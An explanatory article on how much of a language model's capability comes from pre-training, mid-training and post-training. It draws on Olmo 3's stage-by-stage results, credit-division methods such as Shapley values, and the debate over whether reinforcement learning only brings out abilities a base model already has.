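# How much of a language model's capability comes from pre-training, mid-training and post-training

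## What do pre-training, mid-training and post-training do to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust in stages during training. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Mid-training is shorter and usually keeps the same task, but uses selected data rich in mathematics, code, reasoning or long documents. Post-training is everything after that. The model learns to imitate example answers, learns from comparisons between answers, and is trained on problems with a reward for success. The model before post-training is called the base model.

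Most companies publish little about the separate stages, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the data, running time and test scores for each stage of training a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Training data | Time | Maths score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code | about 44 days | 48.4 (base-model tests) |
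| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens of maths, code, questions and answers, instructions, written-out reasoning (two parallel runs) | 1.5 days | 69.7 (base-model tests) |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents | 1 day | 61.4 (base-model tests) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.25 million example answers | 2 days | 66.2 (AIME 2025) |
| Preference training | pairs of better and worse answers | several days | 70.7 (AIME 2025) |
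| Reinforcement learning | problems and prompts in maths, code, instruction following and chat | 5 days | 72.5 (AIME 2025) |
| Longer reinforcement learning | the same | 21 more days | 78.1 (AIME 2025) |

The last column combines results from different tests, so not all of its scores are directly comparable. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and most of the base-model tests are easier. The number of days doesn't measure computing effort, because most of pre-training ran on 1,024 processors and the final stretch of reinforcement learning ran on 224.

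### From raw text to a base model

For every position in a text, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token that comes next. Olmo 3 processed about eight million tokens per adjustment, so training on 5.5 trillion tokens took well over half a million adjustments.

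Pre-training produces a program that continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. But a network that can do a sum will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't. Over trillions of tokens, the network gains a lot of knowledge and some skill at mathematics and programming, though no one set it those tasks.

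The mid-training mix was less than 2% of the size of the pre-training data, yet during mid-training the maths score rose by 21 points and the code score rose from 29.8 to 39.7. At this stage, the data usually become narrower and better while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, drops. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a quick fall in the learning rate from a plateau to almost zero, which can stabilise training and consolidate what the model has already learned. Gains in mid-training may therefore not come from the new data alone. Ettinger and colleagues also included instructions and thinking traces (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) in the mix to prepare the model for post-training.

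They treat the long-context extension as a third stage, though the usual broad definition of mid-training includes it. The extension raised the maximum text length the model can handle from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, but lowered its maths score by eight points.

### From a base model to a finished one

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token task as pre-training, but on different text. Each example is a request followed by a good answer, and the model learns to make that answer likely, token by token. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers for Olmo 3. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It makes capability harder to attribute to a single stage, because part of what Olmo 3 gained from SFT came from the entire training history of those two models.

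Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Olmo 3's developers, Ettinger and colleagues, used direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Many developers use this stage to improve tone and helpfulness, but Ettinger and colleagues also used it to improve reasoning. Training their model further to imitate reasoning traces from Qwen 3 32B had made it worse, but training it to prefer such traces over even poorer answers made it better.

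Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers no example to imitate. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, and writes several solutions. The checker marks each one, say 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The training program then makes the better solutions likelier and the worse ones less likely. Olmo 3's version builds on an algorithm named GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It scores each solution against the others in its group:

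advantage of solution i = (reward of i − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four solutions is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token in a solution more or less likely in proportion to that solution's advantage. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

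If all four solutions are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the average and the problem doesn't change the model. A model can therefore learn from a problem through this form of RLVR only if it already solves that problem some of the time. Much of the argument about post-training depends on this fact.

### Where mid-training begins and ends

Developers were using mid-training before it had that name. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* says that in 2024 some developers added a "cool-down" at the end of pre-training so that a model could handle longer text, while others added a step with high-quality specialist data during post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. However, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom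 models program* (2024) had already used it in April of that year, when it offered business customers "domain-specific mid-training" on their own data. OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Research Scientist, Mid-training* says that the team's work includes activities "classically associated with both pre-training and post-training" and that the team made major contributions to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

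Developers still don't agree on where one stage ends and the next begins. Ettinger and colleagues count mid-training as part of building the base model, and *ReMiT* places it within the pre-training pipeline. But Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, lists "reasoning SFT/mid-training" as a single step after the base model in his summary of DeepSeek-R1's recipe (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). Developers also place long-context training at different points. It came before mid-training in Meta's Llama 3.1, after it in Alibaba's Qwen 3, and only after SFT in GLM-4.5.

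Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, say that mid-training "lacks a standard definition". Their working definition is an intermediate phase, shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning, that uses specialised data mixed with some general text. Without the general text, they call it continued pre-training. Their definition covers the data and when it is used, but other researchers have begun to change the training method too. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* proposes reinforcement learning as the middle stage. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, use reinforcement learning during pre-training, where a fully trained model judges the continuations written by the model being trained.

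How the stages are labelled affects which one gets credit for a model's capability. Published base models have often already been through mid-training, so comparing one with its finished version credits the base model with the gains from mid-training. For Olmo 3, those gains would include 21 points in maths, some of which may come from instructions and thinking traces that another laboratory would have saved for SFT. Developers themselves see the stages as connected. For example, SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement lists choosing data "to boost the ceiling for RL" among the duties of its mid-training staff.

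### Three ways to measure the result

Pre-training loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures the base model at its own task. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each next token of a text it has not trained on:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token | the tokens before it), summed over the N tokens of the text

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.40 after the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. A probability of 0.80 would give a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 would give 4.61. A lower loss is better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. For a loss of 0.92, the perplexity is 2.5, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

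Loss figures are comparable only when they are measured on the same text and the models split text into tokens in the same way. Ettinger and colleagues account for differences in tokenization when they compare small models by dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text. Raschka notes that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds that it tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well in the series OpenAI published in November 2026.

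For tasks with a right answer, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single try. Pass@1 and pass@k at a large k can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 50%. A second model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each try. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@100 is above 99.9%, because the chance of a hundred failures in a row is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The first model is better for a user who wants one good answer, but the second can solve more problems given enough tries. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning increases the range of problems a model can solve or only makes single tries more reliable.

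The third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compares models across years. A single test works poorly over that span because weak models get almost nothing right on a hard test and strong models get almost everything right on an easy one. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Its method assigns a difficulty to each benchmark and a capability to each model, and fits these values jointly to the recorded results. For example, model A might score 90% on an easy test and 40% on a medium one, while model B scores 80% on the same medium test and 30% on a hard one. The medium test places B above A and also lets the method put the easy and hard tests on a common scale, although neither model took both. The zero point and unit are conventions, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Because developers mostly release models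 after post-training, an ECI score usually reflects all the stages together.

### How post-training won its reputation

In March 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, which was trained in three steps that Lambert calls canonical: SFT on answers written by people, training a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers had until then relied mainly on size to improve models, but a modest amount of further training affected the raters' preferences more than a hundredfold difference in size. The term "post-training" became prominent a year later with GPT-4, when OpenAI credited the process with improving factuality and adherence to desired behaviour.

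The work described so far concerned how well a model served its users. With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI applied post-training to reasoning. It used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME. One shows accuracy rising with the compute spent on training, and the other with the compute spent on each answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes them as the start of a new kind of graph. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute required. Even so, the charts showed two new ways to improve a model's ability without a larger base model.

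In January 2025, DeepSeek published results for R1-Zero, a model it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and reasoning placed between the prescribed markers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 sampled answers per question, rose from 15.6% before this training to 71.0% after it. An early version of o1 scored 74.4%. During training, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although this training included no demonstrations of either.

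This 55-point gain from one stage is the clearest single piece of evidence for the effect of post-training. But the base model started at 15.6%, so its samples already included correct solutions for the algorithm to reinforce. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and found that training it on R1's outputs worked better. The company concluded that reasoning patterns discovered by larger base models are crucial.

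The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, according to an estimate in tmychow's essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The essay argues that GPT-4.5 was on trend or above it, although the public reaction seemed to settle the matter in post-training's favour, as many people found the model a letdown beside smaller ones with more elaborate later training. According to the essay, developers had turned to mid-training and post-training because gains were cheaper there, and they would return to pre-training once that changed.

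### The claim

Tan and colleagues write that the patterns a model acquires in pre-training "largely dictate what the model can ultimately do". Raschka writes that a model gains knowledge in pre-training and that post-training lets the model access that knowledge.

Few people dispute that a finished model owes a great deal to pre-training, since post-training an untrained network would produce nothing useful. The contested claim is that most of the recent gain in capability, from the frontier models of late 2024 to those of late 2026, comes from changes to pre-training and mid-training, such as more compute, better data and better architectures. If this is right, applying the best post-training methods of 2026 to a base model from 2024 should close less than half of the gap.

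## Why is it hard to say how much one stage contributed?

The stages may interact, meaning that the gain from one depends on what the others have already done. If so, applying the best post-training of 2026 to a base model from 2024 might close less than half of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 models, and applying post-training from 2024 to a base model from 2026 might also close less than half. The first result alone therefore wouldn't show that the earlier stages contributed most of the improvement.

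### How the order of counting changes the shares

The scores below are invented. They show how one model does on a maths test with and without mid-training and reinforcement learning (RL).

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | 10% | 20% |
| With mid-training | 30% | 70% |

Mid-training alone adds 20 points, RL alone adds 10, and the two together add 60. How much of the 60 we credit to mid-training depends on which stage we count first. It gets 20 points (a third) if we count it first, leaving 40 for RL, and 50 points (five-sixths) if we count RL first. More testing wouldn't settle which split is right, because the table already has the score for every combination.

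Separately, the two stages add 20 and 10 points, or 30 in total. The other 30 points appear only when the model gets both stages, and any way of dividing them is a convention. The best-known convention is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the gain from adding each contributor over all possible orders. Mid-training gets (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 35 points and RL gets (40 + 10) ÷ 2 = 25, which splits the joint 30 points equally. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to divide credit among cooperating models, gives four conditions that no other rule fully meets. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing, and when several games are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

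This rule still requires deciding which stages count as contributors. If pre-training counts too, and a model without it always scores zero, the rule divides the full 70 points into 35 for pre-training, 20 for mid-training and 15 for RL. It also requires a score for every combination of contributors. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which divides credit among the languages in a pre-training mix, notes that an exact answer for K languages takes 2^K − 1 separate pre-training runs, and uses an approximation instead.

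Real stages can interact more strongly than the invented ones. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 500 steps of RL on arithmetic problems to copies of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3, saved at different points in its training. A copy from early in pre-training, after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on average. One from the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. The score before RL was a poor predictor of the gain. Two copies both started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

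Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that nobody can say what RL adds without first describing the base model. In Qu's experiments, small models that could reliably carry out every step of a task still failed to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps made large RL gains possible. Someone who compared only the scores before and after RL would credit those gains entirely to RL, even though they depended on the supervised practice.

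### Four meanings of "accounts for"

People who ask how much of a model's ability comes from one stage may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ. Suppose the invented model that scored 70% went through pre-training, mid-training, a short round of SFT and then RL. Last year's model had the same pre-training, SFT and RL but no mid-training, and scored 20%.

| Question | Invented facts | Answer |
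|---|---|---|
| Which stage came just before the score rose? | The score was 30% before RL and 70% after it | RL |
| Which stage could the score not do without? | Without pre-training, the score would be zero | Pre-training |
| Which stage made this year's model better than last year's? | Only mid-training changed | Mid-training |
| Which stage returns most for the next unit of compute? | One more day of SFT would add three points, and a day of any other stage one | SFT |

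All four answers are right, and people who give different ones may agree on all the facts. When Tan and colleagues write that pre-training largely dictates what a model can do, they mean that the model can't do without that stage. DeepSeek's 55-point gain for R1-Zero shows which stage came just before an improvement. Neither observation settles the dispute over progress from 2024 to 2026, which is about why newer models beat older ones.

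Knowing that a stage is necessary doesn't tell us what share of the score it contributed. In the invented case, the model scores 70, and removing pre-training lowers the score by 70 points, removing mid-training by 50 and removing RL by 40, so the losses add up to 160 points. A stage can also be necessary without explaining the difference between two models, as pre-training was essential in both years but contributed nothing to the improvement.

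In practice, developers change several stages between one model and the next, so people often try to infer a stage's contribution from when models improved. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. But the reasoning model o1 came out five months after April 2024, and OpenAI was already offering its customers mid-training that April. The timing is therefore suggestive, but consistent with a contribution from more than one stage.

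The best way to divide compute between pre-training and RL can change as the budget grows. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute for RL that gave the best pass@1 (success on a single attempt) rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. For pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts), larger models often gained more from extra pre-training. The same experiment could therefore favor RL or pre-training, depending on whether a developer's users want one reliable answer or can check several.

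### Hidden data and mixed stages

Developers of the strongest models rarely disclose their training data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) points out that without the data nobody can tell which reasoning skills the base model had already learned. If a model solves a new kind of problem after RL, outsiders can't rule out that it had already been trained on thousands of similar solutions.

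Mid-training data often include examples written as instructions, as Liu and colleagues note, so many base models, like Olmo 3's, have already been trained on the format that post-training uses. The "before" model in a comparison may also have learned from a post-trained model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on the older V2.5. Comparing V3 with R1 would therefore miss the part of reasoning training's effect that was already present in V3.

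### When the base model only fails to follow the format

A base model can also get a low score because it writes its answers in the wrong place. Most tests use a program called an answer extractor to find the final answer in the model's text. Many extractors look inside a box, a piece of mathematical typesetting code that models learn to use during RL on maths problems. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a question on which a base model and its RL-trained successor both choose option B. The base model states this in a sentence and the successor puts the letter in a box, so a test whose extractor reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

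Lyu measured how much this matters in four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained with RL. The tests were multiple-choice questions outside the subject of the RL training. With extractors copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with an extractor that also accepts answers in plain text, the gain was 4.0 points. By this measure, 82% of the original gain came from a change in format. The figure was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read the responses. Even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, 79% of the gain came from format.

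The size of the effect depends a lot on the models and the extractor. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. On free-form maths problems, both the base models and their successors boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, and the effect almost disappeared for extractors that read the box. Lyu's result is therefore a reason to doubt claims that RL on maths makes small models better at other subjects, but it is much weaker evidence about gains in maths or about frontier models.

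Faults other than format can also lower a base model's score. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the base-model scores in seven RL papers with official figures and found that most were too low. In several cases, the model scored lower after RL than the base model did in a proper test. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and better answer extraction recovered the lost points without any training.

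Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove the problem by training every model on the task before testing it. Each model first got RL on a single example with a known answer, then RL on the test questions themselves, with a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat their base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, though a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

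Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the original gap came from familiarity with the task. But the practice that makes a model familiar with the task is itself post-training, so their result fits equally well with the view that post-training matters a great deal and that a small amount of it provides most of the benefit on these tests.

### When longer thinking counts as better training

Models usually reason at greater length after RL, so part of the gain comes from test-time compute, the computing a model uses to answer a question. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), separated the effect of RL training from that of longer reasoning for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that it was the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The newer model scored 34 points higher on a set of hard competition problems.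 Ord estimates that RL would have added 6 points if the answers had stayed the same length, and that reasoning up to 30 times as long added the other 28.

Epoch AI split the credit for the same two models about evenly between training and test-time compute. Its split differs from Ord's partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off. Epoch AI credits the benefit of that extra text to training, whereas Ord counts it as test-time compute. Epoch AI also converts scores into equivalent amounts of pre-training compute before dividing them, while Ord divides percentage points.

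This is the two-by-two problem again, with answer length in place of mid-training. Ord counts the gain from RL first, at the old length, and then the gain from the extra length. If the older model could have done little with 30 times as many tokens, counting length first would give RL nearly all the credit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replying to Ord's work, accepts that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, but says RL also lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute.

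Developers can also spend additional money on test-time compute instead of training. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* estimates that multiplying test-time compute by 100 gives the same gain as multiplying RL compute by 10,000. Epoch AI considers this estimate uncertain because it depends on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts, which have no numbers on their compute axes, and because RL methods have probably become more efficient since.

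### What each kind of evidence can answer

Scores from before and after a stage are the easiest evidence to get, but they show only which stage came just before a rise. The choice of score can even reverse the result. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with a version trained with DAPO, an RL method. On one set of maths problems, the score in normal use rose by 14.7 points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 200 attempts fell by 13.3 points.

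An ablation removes or replaces one ingredient and repeats the training, which shows whether the model can do without it. R1-Zero was in effect an ablation of SFT, and the model did well at maths without it. If the ingredient is also what changed since last year's model, the ablation helps explain the improvement. But the results of separate ablations don't add up to the total effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this within pre-training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying the compute savings they measured for individual improvements suggested that a modern design would need 21.7 times less compute than an older one, but together the improvements reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. These improvements overlapped, unlike the stages in the invented example, which reinforce each other.

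Researchers who train models from scratch and control the data at every stage can fill in the whole two-by-two table. They can find out what a model needs, and they can move compute between stages to see where adding more helps most. Zhang and colleagues did this with models of 100 million parameters and found that the best division of compute between mid-training and RL depended on how hard the target problems were. The drawback of such controlled experiments is that the models are tiny and the tasks artificial.

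Outsiders can't retrain frontier models, so they mainly use regression across released models to estimate how scores vary with factors such as compute and release date. This can help explain why newer models are better than older ones. For example, Epoch AI fitted a curve of test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's models. From the curve, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI warns that pre-training methods were improving over the same period, which may make the benefit of reasoning training look too small.

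When developers make changes together, such as using a larger base model and more RL, a regression can't easily separate their effects. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) uses regression coefficients to estimate how a base model's skills contribute to its performance after post-training, and describes the results as "predictive associations". Comparing models with equal pre-training loss removes one source of confusion, but any remaining gain may still come partly from better post-training and partly from longer thinking.

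## Why do many researchers think post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has?

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has but doesn't reliably show. Many researchers think post-training is mostly elicitation, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a small change makes a model much better at a task, the model already had most of the ability.
2. Small changes, such as a better prompt or a thousand example answers, make base models much better at many tasks.
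3. Post-training improves models in the same way as these small changes.
4. So post-training mostly brings out abilities that the model already has.

Most of the experiments test whether small changes are enough to make a model show an ability. Researchers have paid less attention to whether a small change could add a new ability, or whether weeks of RL training work in the same way as a prompt.

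### Evidence from the first chatbots

The argument took shape in 2023, when post-training mostly meant turning a base model into a polite and useful assistant through SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). That March, OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams, before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%, though calculus fell from 66.7% to 57.8% and a high-school maths competition rose from 20% to 32%. The prompts included worked examples, which gave the base model a pattern to follow when answering. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the base model did 3–5% better than the released one on medical tests. Both comparisons concern training aimed at behaviour, so they are weak evidence about later RL aimed at maths and code.

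Two months later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves.

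Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The model also did better than one of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their post-trained versions token by token. A post-trained model, such as Llama-2-chat, first wrote an answer. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the post-trained model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" or the start of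 a safety warning. The researchers also wrote a prompt with three example exchanges in the style of an assistant. With this prompt and no further training, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the official fine-tuned versions in the paper's tests.

The overlap can be even higher after reasoning training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that after RL with GRPO, the base and trained models had the same first choice at 95.1% of positions, and only 0.2% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. After SFT, the figures were 78.9% and 5.5%.

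The number of differing tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, though. If 4.9% of the tokens in a 600-token solution differ from the base model's first choice, the trained model chose differently in about 29 places, and any one of those choices can determine whether the rest of the solution is right. The base model also predicts each token from the trained model's preceding text, so its matching predictions show that it can continue a good solution, which is easier than writing one from scratch.

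### Lambert's racing-car analogy

In his Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert defends the elicitation view but rejects the word "superficial". He compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis, and post-training to the aerodynamic improvements a team makes during the season. The best teams gain more from those improvements than from switching to a new chassis. Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of its pre-training stayed the same. He counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of what he calls elicitation happens during mid-training.

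Lambert objects to the word "superficial" because RL on maths problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on a wide range of tests. His main evidence for elicitation is that this RL needs few problems. Developers used to fine-tune models on millions of maths solutions (14.3 million in one case), but RL on a few thousand problems now produces much higher scores.

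But the number of problems understates how much information the model gets from RL, because the model makes many attempts and the checker's verdict on each one is new information.

### Sampling a base model differently

If RL only makes a model give its better answers more often, a different way of choosing answers might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method they call power sampling. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the probability of a whole solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Power sampling raises that product to the fourth power, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

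Low temperature, a common setting, also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a model could write four solutions. One starts with token A and has a probability of 40%, and three start with token B and have 20% each. With both methods set to the same strength, low temperature compares only the first tokens, where B leads by 60% to 40%, so it picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling compares whole solutions, so it picks the one that starts with A 84% of the time.

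No program can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the result in steps:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the two versions and keeps one of them. The rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, favours likelier text but sometimes accepts a less likely version.
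4. After ten rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

Nothing in this procedure uses the correct answer or a second model. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
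| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RL with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between the base model and the RL-trained one, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so some of the improvement came from test-time compute. Sampling at a low temperature closed 67% of the gap with no extra compute, which suggests that much of the apparent gain from RL depended on how Karan and Du sampled the base model.

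The RL in this comparison was also modest. Karan and Du trained only on problems from the MATH dataset, and the average answer grew from 600 to 671 tokens, a far smaller increase than R1-Zero's. Power sampling also easily beat GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but that model had already been through post-training and GRPO had barely improved its maths score.

Prompts can change a base model's score as much as sampling does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raise base models' scores on MATH500, though on harder problems they can limit how long a model reasons. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the base model Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500 with the prompt template of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model made from it by RL. The base model scored 10.8%, while another team got 61.1% from it with a different prompt.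 The measured gain from RL was therefore 81 points in the first evaluation and 35 in the second.

### Steering a base model with directions from a reasoning model

The 61.1% score comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to rebuild reasoning models by adding a few simple parts to their base models:

1. The reasoning model solves problems while the researchers record its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. A small network called a sparse autoencoder sorts its sentences into 5 to 15 categories, each a kind of reasoning step.
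2. The researchers feed these solutions to the base model and mark every position where the two models would choose different tokens.
3. For each category, they search for a direction: a list of numbers that, added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to choose the reasoning model's token.
4. The base model then solves new problems while the reasoning model runs beside it. Where the two agree on the next token, the program leaves the base model alone. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the program adds the matching direction.

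For four reasoning models trained with RL, steering the base models at only 5–12% of tokens closed an average of about 76% of the gap to the reasoning models. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, steering raised the base model's score on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. On the harder MATH500, the base model's score rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8%. When the researchers replaced the steering directions with random ones, the base model did worse than with no steering.

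Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base model can already carry out the individual reasoning steps and learns from RL when to use them. But this doesn't show that the base model could reach these scores alone, because the reasoning model determined when to intervene and which kind of step to prompt. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach may be the hard part of solving a problem, in which case RL would be teaching the model a large part of how to reason.

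Steering recovered much less of the gap, only about 11%, in four models that had learned by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Venhoff and colleagues think this is because imitating another model teaches new kinds of reasoning step, though they note that their search may have failed to find the right directions. If they are right, distillation, a common part of post-training, does more than bring out abilities a model already has.

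### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

R1-Zero began to recheck its steps during RL, but other researchers have found the same behaviour in base models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) used deliberately misleading examples to test copies of OLMo 2 saved during pre-training. Later copies pointed out errors more often and corrected more of them. On one programming task, the model began to identify errors well before it could fix them. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found unprompted self-reflection in about 0.6% of a pre-trained model's attempts at MATH500 problems. RL can make a rare behaviour common if that behaviour leads to more correct answers.

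Kou and colleagues measured how often models write "wait", a word reasoning models often use before they reconsider a step. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pre-training and 4 times after mid-training on data that included written-out reasoning. The researchers also examined 18 models trained by RL directly from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed rare in 17 of the 18, and similar expressions such as "hmm" didn't replace it.

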